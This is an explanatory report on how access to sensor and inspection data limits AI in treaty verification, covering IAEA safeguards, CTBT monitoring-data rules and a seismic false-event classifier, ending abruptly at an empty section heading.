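# Does Access to Sensor and Inspection Data Limit AI in Treaty Verification?

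## How treaties are verified and what could limit AI's help

Treaty verification means collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a state is complying with a treaty, as a panel of government experts described it in a report to the United Nations (2007). It matters most in arms control, where a state that cheats in secret may gain a military advantage over states that comply. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help sort and analyse the information because it can go through seismic records, surveillance footage and satellite pictures much faster than people can. But how much AI can improve verification also depends on access to this evidence. Much of it is confidential, some goes only to governments, and a state or company can cut off the supply.

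Most verification follows the same sequence. A state declares what it has, other states or an international agency measure and inspect, analysts compare the findings with the declaration, and governments judge the result. One example is New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and expired in February 2026. While it was fully working, the two governments exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, notified each other of changes, and inspected each other's bases. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that under treaties of this type inspectors check only a selection of what the other side has declared. The aim is an acceptable chance of catching a false entry, with expense and disruption that both sides can bear.

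The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the same sequence to civilian nuclear material. Its safeguards are the inspections, measurements and analysis it uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use. Between visits, seals and cameras help the agency maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been. Inspectors have to establish that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to establish, because showing that no undeclared store exists means searching a whole country, not just counting the fuel rods in a declared store.

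No verification system provides certainty on either point. Governments instead seek what Mayhew and colleagues call "sufficient confidence", and the level they need depends on the stakes, the other side's record and the state of relations. Even where an international body does the verifying, the United Nations panel left the final assessment of compliance to the states party to the treaty.

### Who holds the evidence

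| Kind of evidence | Examples | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| State declarations | Numbers and locations of missiles; inventories of nuclear material | The other parties to the treaty, or the agency that receives the declaration |
| Sensor data | Seismic records, radiation readings, images from government satellites | The government or organization that runs the sensors, and the states with which it shares the data |
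| Inspection data | Measurements, samples and seal checks at a facility | The inspecting state or agency, usually under a duty of confidentiality |
| Open sources | Scientific papers, trade records, news reports, commercial satellite imagery | Publishers and companies, and anyone able to find or buy the material |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which is not yet in force, has its own worldwide sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The network's stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. The CTBTO, the organization in Vienna that prepares the treaty's verification, processes the recordings at its International Data Centre (IDC) and sends them to the states that have signed. Outside researchers can get a limited share under contract. Governments also run their own satellites and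 other sensors, which arms controllers call "national technical means". These produce intelligence, which a government shares when it chooses to.

The IAEA uses several of these kinds of evidence at once. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists information the state provides, information from the agency's own activities, and any other information relevant to safeguards. Commercial satellite imagery is in the last category. The agency acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017.

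People in this field use "access" in two senses. An inspector with access to a building can collect new data, while an analyst with access to a database can use data that somebody has already collected. The term "access rule" applies only to the second sense and means a law, contract, policy or practice that determines who may see, use or pass on existing data.

### What a model needs

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build one that flags suspicious events, they need many past events, usually each with a label that gives the correct answer, such as an expert's verdict that a seismic event was real. They also need a test set, which is a group of labelled examples kept out of training and used afterwards to count the model's mistakes. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which reports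 on a workshop with 30 outside experts, adds that the training data must be representative. A model fitted to camera footage from one plant may do badly at another with a different layout and equipment.

Violations are rare, which causes problems at every stage. Parada and colleagues note that images relevant to the spread of nuclear weapons are scarce because they are sensitive, there are few historical cases, and a state could take many different routes to a weapon. Images of ordinary sites are plentiful, but an expert still has to mark the relevant objects by hand.

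Having few confirmed violations also makes a model hard to test. If the record holds five and a new model catches all of them, that is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that catches only 55% of violations in the long run would do the same about one time in twenty. To rule out a detection rate of 95% or lower by the same standard, developers would need a model to catch all of 59 confirmed violations. Many kinds of violation have far fewer confirmed cases in the historical record.

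Developers can partly work around the shortage. According to the IAEA workshop report, they can take a model already trained on a broad collection of images and text and adapt it with very few labelled examples, a method called few-shot learning. They can also add synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones, though the report advises checking how well this works in real conditions. Another option is to train a model only on normal activity and have it flag anything that departs from it. This removes the need for examples of cheating, but unusual events are much more common than illegal ones, so analysts should expect many false alarms.

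An invented example shows how many. A monitoring agency screens 100,000 events a year, of which 10 are violations. Its model catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent events, which sounds very good. The result is 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. In general, if *p* is the share of events that are violations, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

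*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With these numbers, only 0.9% of alarms are real, so an agency that acted on every alarm would soon exhaust its inspectors and lose the patience of its member states.

The agency could reduce false alarms by improving the model or by collecting more data. If developers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, analysts would face 100 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones. Alternatively, the agency could keep the original model and buy satellite pictures of every flagged site. If the pictures supported nine in ten of the real violations and only one in a hundred of the false alarms, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. To match that without the pictures, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold. This assumes that errors in the two sources are independent, which may not be true in practice. A large mining blast could resemble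 a nuclear test on a seismograph and also leave freshly disturbed ground visible in the picture.

### Five possible limits

When AI fails to help with verification, the obstacle may be any of the following.

- Nobody collected the data. No sensor stood close enough, or no inspector could enter. A signal too faint to recover from the background noise belongs here as well, because the recording holds no usable trace of the event.
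- The data exist, but an access rule keeps them from people who could use them. *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards*, a US technical report, gives the case of plant operators who regard their data as proprietary, so that the IAEA may not see all of it.
- The data lack labels, so developers can neither train a model on them properly nor measure its errors.
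- The model is too weak. The evidence is there and an expert with enough time could find it, but the software misses it or buries it in false alarms.
- The people who must act on the result do not accept it as evidence. The IAEA workshop report, for instance, states that AI cannot recommend safeguards conclusions, however accurate it may be.

Two thought experiments help identify the limit in a particular case. One imagines a better model with the same data, and the other imagines the same model with more data. If only the better model would change the outcome, the software was the limit. If only more data would change it, the remedy depends on whether those data already exist. A government or company can release existing records by changing a rule, but missing records require a new sensor or inspection, which may come too late for a past event.

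Either more data or a stronger model can ease a shortage of labels. An expert can label old records, which amounts to adding data, and a stronger model may need fewer labels. If neither change would help, the problem is probably whether governments accept the result or what they are willing to do about it.

### Three views of what matters most

Specialists have reasons for putting access first. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre for nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, introduces a study of 31 arms control agreements by listing the depth of inspectors' access among the factors that decide whether a treaty can credibly deter cheating. The study starts from this premise rather than establishing it, but the history of safeguards supports it. Until 1991 the IAEA looked mainly at declared material in declared facilities, a system that was not built to find a secret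 weapons programme like the one then discovered in Iraq. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the agency's board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which obliges states that adopt it to report more and to open more places to inspectors. South Africa went further after giving up its nuclear weapons and let inspectors go anywhere at any time, which allowed them to reconstruct what the programme had done. In either country, better analysis of the old declarations would have been a poor substitute for wider access. Both cases concern access to places, however, so they are weaker evidence that opening existing databases to more analysts would help as much.

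Some argue that more capable AI would help verification because there is already more evidence than people can read. Parada and colleagues describe a widening gap between the number of analysts and the volume of potentially relevant information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, argues in *Signals in the Noise* that machine learning could expose traces that illicit traders in nuclear goods leave in public data. Inspectors have also seen gains with data they already hold. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that a tool trained by inspectors cut the events needing close manual review from 700 in six months to 11. This saves a lot of labour if the other 689 events contained nothing of interest, but the reduction alone does not show whether they did.

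People can also overlook what is in plain view. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how researchers outside government found about 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. A colleague had noticed inflatable domes over silos at a training area, and within a month researchers had used the domes to find three more silo fields in commercial satellite images. Analysts had lacked a clue about what to look for, and a good model might in principle have supplied it. However, silo fields are enormous and stand in open desert, while no improvement in image analysis would reveal a warhead inside a closed building.

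A different school thinks that both sides of this argument overrate information. The United Nations panel called the political will of states "crucial", and warned that some violations may be undetectable or impossible to confirm as illicit. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert and that each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The talks failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Better seismology might have narrowed the gap, and Daley accepts that technical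 evidence limits the range of plausible positions, but someone still had to choose a point within that range.

Governments have sometimes accepted a great deal of doubt about compliance. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, note that the United States never ratified SALT II, the missile treaty of 1979, yet both sides observed it until 1986 without on-site inspections. Each side relied on satellites and other intelligence, and did not hide its forces from the other's satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed far more intrusive checks but still collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues blame much of the collapse on the parties' failure to use the commission that existed to settle disputes over compliance.

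These views are hard to separate because a change in the software can affect what states are willing to share. Daley makes this argument about a possible agreement between the United States and China to monitor the training of AI systems, but the reasoning comes from older arms control. Records that a state hands over to prove compliance may also reveal military or commercial secrets, and better analysis extracts more from the same records, including those the other side has stored for years. A state that expects this may hand over less. The two thought experiments treat the model and the data as separate, but where Daley's mechanism operates, a better model may have less data to analyze.

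## Who may use the data from nuclear test monitoring stations

Nuclear test monitoring is a good case for distinguishing missing data from restricted data. An archive in Vienna holds recordings going back about 30 years, and the main rules on who may use them are public. Governments that have signed the CTBT can get all the recordings, but the terms for everyone else are poorly suited to how developers train large models.

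### From station to national data centre

The IMS has four kinds of station. Seismic stations monitor the ground, hydroacoustic stations monitor the oceans, and infrasound stations monitor the air for sound too low for people to hear. These three help to locate an event and give clues to whether it was natural, but they cannot reliably tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. The system needs radionuclide stations to do that. They collect radioactive particles from the air, and some also sample noble gases such as xenon. Oleson explains in *Beyond the bomb* (2015) that xenon is among the substances most likely to escape from an underground test because it hardly reacts with anything.

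By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 stations in the treaty's plan had been certified, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Certified stations still break down and lose their connections. The last column below, from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), gives the average availability of data from certified stations.

| Station type | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
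|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.5% |

Recordings travel to the IDC over a closed network of satellite and land links, with digital signatures to show that nobody has altered them. Most stations send data routinely, while the auxiliary seismic stations send theirs on request. Software at the IDC looks for signals in each station's data and works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. According to CTBTO's public guide, *International Data Centre*, governments receive automatic event lists one, four and six hours after an event, and human analysts correct the results and issue a Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days. Radioactive evidence comes later because the material can take days or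 weeks to drift to a station.

The IDC sends the raw recordings and its own results to national data centres, which are usually earthquake institutes or radiation agencies. These centres do their own analysis. The IDC screens out events that look natural, but governments decide whether an explosion was nuclear.

The CTBTO can already apply AI to all of this data. In 2025 the member states' working group on verification approved NET-VISA as the new starting point for the analysts' review. NET-VISA is a machine-learning program that combines signals from across the network into a list of probable events. Access rules therefore mainly affect people outside the organization who might build something better.

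### What the treaty provides

Several provisions of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty protect confidentiality. Article II, paragraph 6 requires the CTBTO to request only the information it needs and to protect what it learns about civil and military activities. Paragraph 7 requires governments to keep confidential any data they receive in confidence, and to use it only in connection with their rights and obligations under the treaty. Article IV, paragraph 8 calls for "all necessary measures" to protect information obtained through verification about activities and facilities.

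Governments have equal access to the data. Article IV, paragraph 9 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty makes verification information available to every party, subject to the protections in paragraph 8. Paragraph 14 provides for "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", and paragraph 18 gives each party a right to everything that reaches the International Data Centre (IDC). A small state with no satellites of its own can therefore examine the same recordings as the United States.

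The treaty addresses scientific use of the data in a single sentence. Article IV, paragraph 10 rules out any reading of the treaty as "restricting the international exchange of data for scientific purposes". The American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the Seismological Society of America favour the broadest interpretation of this clause, with open distribution to all potential users. They set out that position in AGU's *Position Statement on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

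The wording prevents a government from citing the treaty as a reason to block scientific exchange, but it does not oblige anyone to hand over a recording. Paragraph 14 also makes each state responsible for using IMS data in line with the confidentiality rule in Article II. How freely a state may share the data therefore depends largely on whether a routine seismic recording counts as something it receives "in confidence", and governments have disagreed about that.

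The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. By August 2025 only 35 had done so, and the nine that had not included China and the United States. Until all 44 ratify, a Preparatory Commission runs the monitoring system provisionally and decides who may use the data. Its members are the 187 State Signatories, the states that have signed the treaty, whether or not they have ratified it.

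The United Nations library lists a one-page CTBTO *Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products*, dated 13 November 1998 and covering the preparatory period. A later policy, from the Commission's thirteenth session, allowed outside organizations limited access because the secretariat wanted scientists to help develop and improve the IMS and the IDC, and some of them needed data to do so. CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, from the fourteenth session, set rules for applying this policy. Contractors would see only what their task required and would lose access once the contract ended.

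Those rules still apply, but to many more people. The CTBTO drew them up for contractors improving its test-ban monitoring system, and it now uses the same document as the policy for its virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC). Through vDEC, research organizations can obtain IMS data for approved projects, such as tracking whales by their calls.

Changing the terms would take broad agreement. All of the Commission's policy-making bodies aim to decide by consensus, according to *Governing the Atom Brief 7 CTBTO* (2024), a guide from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament. So a few determined opponents could probably hold up a reform. Reform might become easier once the treaty enters into force. Under Article II, the future conference of parties should also seek consensus on matters of substance, but it can decide most of them by a two-thirds vote if another 24 hours of effort don't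 produce consensus.

### Applying for data through vDEC

CTBTO's *vDec* page describes a three-stage application process. Applicants first check that their project fits the policy and that their organization is willing to sign a contract, since the scheme is not generally open to individuals. They then fill in a web form and send an email describing the research and why they need the data. Finally, the CTBTO reviews the proposal. If it approves, the organization's legal representative and every participating researcher sign a confidentiality contract, but there is no charge for the data.

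Few groups use this route. In December 2025 there were 28 active contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries.

The published conditions do not mention machine learning, so the right-hand column below is an inference from their wording. The CTBTO might apply them less strictly in a particular contract.

| Condition | Likely effect on a large model (inference) |
|---|---|
| Only the data necessary for the study, within limits of time and area | Developers would have to justify each region and period in advance. This suits a model for one region better than a general model, which benefits from as much varied data as possible. |
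| At most three authorized persons | Only three people could request data. Colleagues could work on the project if they signed the contract, so a large team would face delay more than exclusion. |
| Authorized persons must give their nationality | International teams might think carefully about whom to name. The conditions do not list nationality as a ground for refusal. |
| No redistribution to third parties | Developers could not send recordings to outside labellers, and might need permission to use a commercial cloud service. |
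| No publication of raw data | Nobody could post the training set or test set online. |
| Access ends with the contract | Updating the model with new events would require a new or extended contract. |

The ban on sharing raw data would probably harm reproducibility most. In much of machine learning, progress depends on rival groups comparing their models on a public test set. Developers who used IMS data could publish their code and a list of the stations and dates they used, but anyone who wanted to repeat the work would need a separate contract to get the same records. This may be only a nuisance for a small study, but it means that few people will check the results of a large one.

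It is also unclear whether developers could release the finished model. The rules allow publication of research outcomes, and a trained model seems to be one. However, large models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, and a model that could reproduce long stretches of a recording might breach the ban on redistribution. A small classifier that returns only "earthquake" or "explosion" is much less likely to cause this problem. Applicants would be wise to settle this question before they sign, because contractors must give the secretariat an advance copy of any publication, which counts as approved if the secretariat does not object within five working days.

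The contractor procedures also exclude bulletins that incorporate the IDC's event screening, which sets aside events that are probably natural. Outside developers may be able to obtain analysts' judgements about where and when events happened, but they would apparently have to find or create their own labels to distinguish explosions from natural events, which is the most important distinction in a test ban.

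A well-funded laboratory could easily store the whole archive. The CTBTO's network carried an average of 36 gigabytes of data and products a day in 2025. Thirty years at that rate would come to just under 400 terabytes, and the true figure is probably lower because daily traffic used to be much smaller. The rules also allow access to data covering long periods in principle, since researchers have already trained a classifier on ten years of IDC records. But the rules make it difficult to request everything just because it might turn out to be useful, which is how many developers of large models prefer to work.

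### Why governments keep control

The strongest practical reason for the restrictions is that the CTBTO does not own the stations that produce the data. Article IV, paragraph 17 puts the network under the authority of the secretariat but leaves ownership and operation with the host states. Of the 89 hosts, 50 had signed a formal agreement with the Commission by the end of 2025, and 42 of these agreements were in force. A host can also withhold its data. China agreed only in 2013 to send data from ten of its sites to Vienna (Physics Today, *China agrees to participate in nuclear test ban data sharing*, 2013), and some Russian stations stopped transmitting in 2019. Daley's argument that states may share less when others can learn more from the data also applies here, since some hosts might stop contributing if the archive were open to everyone.

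Monitoring stations can also reveal activities other than nuclear tests that host states want to keep secret. Infrasound stations detect aircraft, rockets and many kinds of explosions, and radionuclide stations detect releases from reactors. Article IV, paragraph 7 recognizes a state's right to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty. Better AI models would presumably make this concern more serious, because they could detect faint signals from military or industrial activity that analysts now treat as noise.

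Governments also want to reach their own judgement about a suspicious event before the public does. In *Nuclear knowledge* (2013), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article, Alexander Kmentt, then the Austrian foreign ministry's director for disarmament, supported openness after nuclear accidents but said that data on a suspected test need secrecy. An early and mistaken claim of a test could inflame a crisis. But independent analysts already use open data to publish assessments of North Korean tests, often before the CTBTO has briefed its members. Closing the IMS archive does not stop them from publishing, but it leaves them with less evidence.

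### How the rules have loosened

Access to the data has widened more because of disasters than because of legal argument. Randy Bell, who directed the IDC when Oleson interviewed him, recalled an early concern that the data were only for test monitoring. After IMS sensors recorded the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, the member states agreed to let tsunami warning centres use seismic and hydroacoustic data. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements for this purpose.

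The accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011 tested the rules again. IMS stations measured the radioactive plume, and the CTBTO sent the results to governments every day, but it could not publish them because its member states had given it no mandate to release radionuclide data about accidents. In *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*, Butler quoted Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish defence researcher who had once led the CTBTO's radionuclide development unit. De Geer wanted all the data made public and blamed certain member states for the secrecy. He believed that Swedish law let Sweden do as it liked with its copy, but called confidentiality a "grey zone". Austria published data anyway, and Germany and the Philippines followed.

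The episode suggests that keeping IMS data confidential depends on the restraint of individual governments as well as on the Commission's decisions. It is also some evidence that openness does not drive host countries away, since China agreed to share its data two years after the Fukushima data releases. This evidence is limited because readings from a civilian accident are less sensitive than recordings from near a weapons site, and nobody knows how China would have reacted to the release of those.

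Researchers can also get into the archive if their government is willing to help. Each State Signatory nominates its own authorized users through official channels, according to CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal* page, and each decides how to run its national data centre. A government could therefore nominate its own AI specialists and let them work with the full archive, without the limits of a vDEC contract. Giving the data to a private company would be harder to reconcile with Article II. In practice, the access rule most restricts independent researchers and people whose governments take little interest in test monitoring.

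The changes described in the CTBTO's latest annual report mainly help official users. A new version of the secure portal, released in December 2025, removed some earlier limits on data. Over roughly the same period, the amount of data users took each month from one of the data-streaming services rose from an average of 600 gigabytes in 2024 to 1.8 terabytes. Since 2022 the organization has also run a programme for states that had the right to full access but lacked the equipment and trained staff to use the data, and 17 of them have set up or revived a national data centre. A vDEC reform would not have helped these states.

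### The case for opening, and what is already open

Outside researchers can improve monitoring even when they have no interest in nuclear tests. Bell told Oleson that what one scientist filters out as noise may be the signal another is looking for, so an algorithm written to pick out whales or meteors may also help the IDC find smaller explosions. The conference abstract *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* adds that data quality improves when many scientists work with the recordings. Both accounts come from people with a reason to promote the system, and neither measures the gain. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it should work better with thousands of users than with 60.

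By comparison, much of seismology already shares its data freely. The Global Seismographic Network, a worldwide set of research stations, puts its recordings online for anyone to download. Robert Woodward and Katrin Hafner worked for IRIS, the American university consortium that helped run the network. In *The Value of Open Data from Globally Distributed Geophysical Instrumentation Networks* (2021), they write that its designers meant it for studying earthquakes and the structure of the Earth, but researchers went on to use the data to study landslides, glaciers, wildfires and the climate. They credit this wider use to the data being "completely open and unrestricted" and easy to find. A developer can train a model on such data, publish the training set and invite others to beat the result without anyone signing a contract.

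Open networks can replace the IMS only in some places. Woodward and Hafner note that the IMS can supply data for regions where no other data are available. But because IMS stations are spread thinly to cover the whole globe, a dense regional network may record a small event better than the nearest IMS station does. Even official analysts benefit from using both, and the CTBTO has improved the software it gives to national data centres to make it easier to combine IMS data with recordings from local and global networks.

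For outsiders who need recordings of nuclear explosions, a repository funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency may be a better source than the IMS. It holds more than 84,000 recordings from 821 explosions, and researchers can request access, according to *WFNE nuclear data repository now open for users’ access*, an announcement by Leidos, the American contractor behind the repository. The IMS has had few nuclear explosions to record. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 but fewer than a dozen since, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025), and six of the later tests were North Korean tests at a single site. Nearly all of the explosions in the repository took place before the IMS existed, so a model trained on them may perform differently on data from IMS stations.

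The data outsiders lack is mostly the IMS stations' routine record of earthquakes, mine blasts and background noise over many years. A model needs that record to keep false alarms down. Open networks supply similar data for seismic monitoring in well-covered regions, but they cannot replace data from the radionuclide stations, whose readings are the main evidence that an explosion was nuclear.

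## A classifier trained on ten years of test-ban data

Researchers with access to the IMS's routine record of earthquakes, mine blasts and noise have used it to train a model. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, trained on ten years of the IDC's event lists, that picks out false events, which the IDC's software has wrongly pieced together from unrelated signals. Two of the four authors are at Tel Aviv University, and the other two work at Israel's national data centre, which has full access to the IMS archive.

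False events take up analysts' time. The conference talk *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023) points out that the automatic lists are the first IDC products that would show a suspicious explosion. Analysts therefore have to look at each event before they discard it. The IDC now allows itself ten days for the Reviewed Event Bulletin, but the target is two days once the treaty is in force, so analysts will have to work faster then.

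### How analysts' corrections become labels

The first of the IDC's three automatic lists, Standard Event List 1 (SEL1), uses data from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. In the years Cohen and colleagues studied, a 1990s program called Global Association compiled this list. For each point on a grid covering the Earth, the program checks which signals could have come from an event there. So many signals arrive every day that some unrelated ones appear to come from the same event.

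Analysts work from the last of the three lists, SEL3. They remove false events and add real ones that the software missed. The resulting list is the Late Event Bulletin (LEB). Governments receive the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which contains only the LEB events that enough stations recorded.

Cohen and colleagues labelled SEL1 events by comparing them with the LEB. They counted an SEL1 event as valid if exactly one LEB event lay within 5 degrees of it (about 550 kilometres), began within 60 seconds of it and shared signals from at least two stations. They counted all other SEL1 events as invalid. The study needed no extra labelling because the analysts had already done it in their normal work. Few other areas of verification have a comparable supply of expert labels.

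The resulting data set has 587,407 SEL1 events from October 2013 to November 2023, of which 41.63% are valid. The data came from 45 primary seismic stations, although the team dropped one that had contributed nothing to SEL1. The team also left out events below magnitude 2.5. It trained its models on events before November 2022 and tested them on 61,658 events from the following year. Testing on later data is fairly close to real use, where a model has to classify events that happen after its training.

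The labels have two weaknesses. First, an invalid event may still contain real signals. If the software merges two real events into one, the merged event has two matches in the LEB and counts as invalid. Anyone who deleted it without reviewing it might lose both real events unless a later list recovered them. Second, the LEB is incomplete. In one trial, analysts went back over three days of data with a newer program and found 42 real events that the LEB lacked. Global Association had missed those events too, so they probably caused few wrong labels in SEL1. However, no filter could have recovered them, because a filter can only remove events from a list.

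### Why a silent station is evidence

Suppose the software proposes an event because three distant stations picked up signals at about the right times. If a sensitive station close to the proposed location recorded nothing, an analyst will doubt that the event happened. According to *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, a companion paper, standard software relies almost entirely on the stations that detected something and ignores the ones that didn't.

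Cohen and colleagues turned the analyst's reasoning into numbers. From LEB events going back to 2004, they estimated how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size, depth and location. For every event in SEL1, they then calculated how probable the whole pattern of readings would be if the event were real. In simplified form, this likelihood is

*L* = (product of *p* × *t* × *a* over the stations that detected the event) × (product of 1 − *p* over the active stations that did not).

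Here *p* is the probability that a station would detect the event. The value of *t* is high if the signal arrived when a seismic wave from the event's location should have, and *a* is high if the signal's strength fits the event's magnitude and distance.

Some invented numbers show how the second product works. If a nearby station has a 95% chance of detecting such an event but detects nothing, the likelihood is multiplied by 0.05. A noisy station on the other side of the world might have only a 10% chance, so if it detects nothing, the likelihood is multiplied by 0.9 and barely changes. If three stations with a 95% chance all detect nothing, the combined factor is about 1 in 8,000. This assumes that the stations miss events independently. The team considers this a reasonable approximation, since an event's size and position explain most of what the stations' readings have in common.

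A station's failure to detect a signal is weaker evidence when the station was likely to miss it anyway. Golriz, Steinberg and colleagues show in *Characterizing Seismic Stations' Detection Capabilities with Supervised Learning* that detection at one IMS station varies with the time of day. Stations can also be out of service. Cohen and colleagues leave inactive stations out of the calculation and assume that outages are unrelated to the event. That assumption is sensible for breakdowns, but if a state switched off a station to hide a test, it would be wrong and the calculation would exclude the station that mattered most.

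The team splits the likelihood into separate scores for detections, non-detections, arrival times and signal strengths, and averages each over the number of stations involved. A simple classifier then combines these scores with the event's depth, magnitude and station counts to decide the outcome. An analyst who disagrees with the result can see which score was responsible.

The team kept the event's location out of this last step. Location would probably have improved the predictions, because false events are more common in some places than in others. But a filter that was more likely to reject events from certain regions would help a cheating state choose where to test.

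### Results

Cohen and colleagues compared five classifiers. Three use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The other two are random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen real event a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The last column shows the share of false events each model rejects when it is set to keep 95% of real events.

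| Model | Inputs | AUROC | False events rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (baseline) | Depth, magnitude, station counts | 0.865 | 30.2% |
| Logistic regression | Baseline plus scores for arrival times and signal strengths | 0.876 | 34.6% |
| Logistic regression | Baseline plus all fit scores | 0.925 | 59.2% |
| Random forest | Which stations were active and which detected the event | 0.931 | 64.2% |
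| Random forest | Station pattern, baseline and all fit scores | 0.948 | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing which stations detected an event and which did not. Arrival times and signal strengths help only a little, probably because the IDC's software attaches a signal to an event only if the timing fits. Even false events therefore tend to have plausible arrival times.

The next table applies these rates to 1,000 automatic events, assuming the same share of real events as in the whole data set. That gives 416 real events and 584 false ones.

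| | Baseline | Logistic regression with all fit scores | Best random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events kept | 395 | 395 | 395 |
| Real events lost | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| False events rejected | 176 | 346 | 419 |
| False events left | 408 | 238 | 165 |
| Total left to review | 803 | 633 | 560 |

With the best model, analysts would have 560 events to examine instead of 1,000, and about 70% of the 560 would be real. But they would lose the 21 real events that fall below the threshold. Over a year with as many events as the test year, deleting everything below this threshold would discard almost 1,300 real events, or three or four a day, which is a lot for a system meant to miss nothing important.

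A stricter setting would lose fewer real events. *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, a poster by Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues for the CTBTO's 2025 conference, reports similar results for an earlier version of the classifier, which caught 72% of false events while flagging 5% of real ones. When limited to flagging 1% of real events, it still caught 45% of the false ones. In the example of 1,000 events, it would reject about 263 false events and lose about four real ones.

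Analysts could also keep every event and use the score to decide which ones need a closer look. According to the poster, many of the real events with low scores contained errors, such as a missing signal from a station that had detected the event but that the software had failed to attach. The score rose sharply once analysts corrected the error. A low score can therefore help analysts find errors in real events, and the companion paper suggests using the classifier as a support tool for them.

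The logistic regression with all the fit scores may be a better choice than the random forests, even though it performed worse, because it is easier to explain to a government that disputes a result. The team also excluded location as a direct input, but the list of stations that detected an event gives a rough idea of where it happened. The forests are flexible enough that they might use this list to rate events from particular regions as less credible.

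None of these figures measures how well the classifier would handle a nuclear explosion. It separates real events from false ones, and counts both earthquakes and nuclear explosions as real. The test year contained no known nuclear test, and the nine years of training data contained only the three that North Korea carried out in 2016 and 2017. The 5% loss is also an average over all real events. Losses might be higher among small events that only a few stations can detect, and a state trying to hide a test would want it to look like one of those.

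### Whether the model or the data was the limit

The study shows that people who already had the archive could use it to reject many more false events. The share rejected rose from 30% to 72% without any new sensor or change in the rules. Some of this gain came from giving the classifier information that was already available but that the baseline lacked, so it cannot all be attributed to a better model. The study was not designed to compare better models with better access, and every classifier in the main experiment used the same archive.

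A simulation in the same paper gives better evidence on the value of additional data. It used an invented network of 50 sensors and varied the number of training events. Logistic regression with the fit scores reached an AUROC of 0.816 after training on 100 events. A random forest that saw only the raw readings reached 0.747 after training on 10,000. In a second version, in which silence was more informative, the figures were 0.867 and 0.819. In both versions, knowing how signals weaken with distance helped more than having a hundred times as much training data.

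This result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the simulated events followed the same kind of model that produced the scores. Still, the scores lost little accuracy when the team deliberately set that model's parameters 25% too high or too low. On the real data, with more than 500,000 training events, the random forest with only the station pattern slightly outperformed the logistic regression with all the fit scores. Expert knowledge seems to help most when data are scarce. A research group with expertise in seismology that can obtain only a few years of records from one region under a vDEC contract might therefore be at less of a disadvantage than the size of the archive suggests.

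Larger models might do even better. Logistic regression and random forests are old methods that run on an ordinary computer. The team also reduced each station's recording to an arrival time and a signal strength, leaving out the wave's direction and apparent speed and the recording itself. A US project has already built a neural network that uses the recordings to filter out Global Association's false events. Cohen and colleagues did not test a large neural network, so their results don't show how much a frontier model would add.

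Access is the first limit for outsiders, because the false events are mistakes that one particular program makes with one network's data, and nobody could learn to recognize them without SEL1 and the analysts' corrections. The CTBTO and national data centres have both, and their limit was how well they used this data.

### A classifier built on public data

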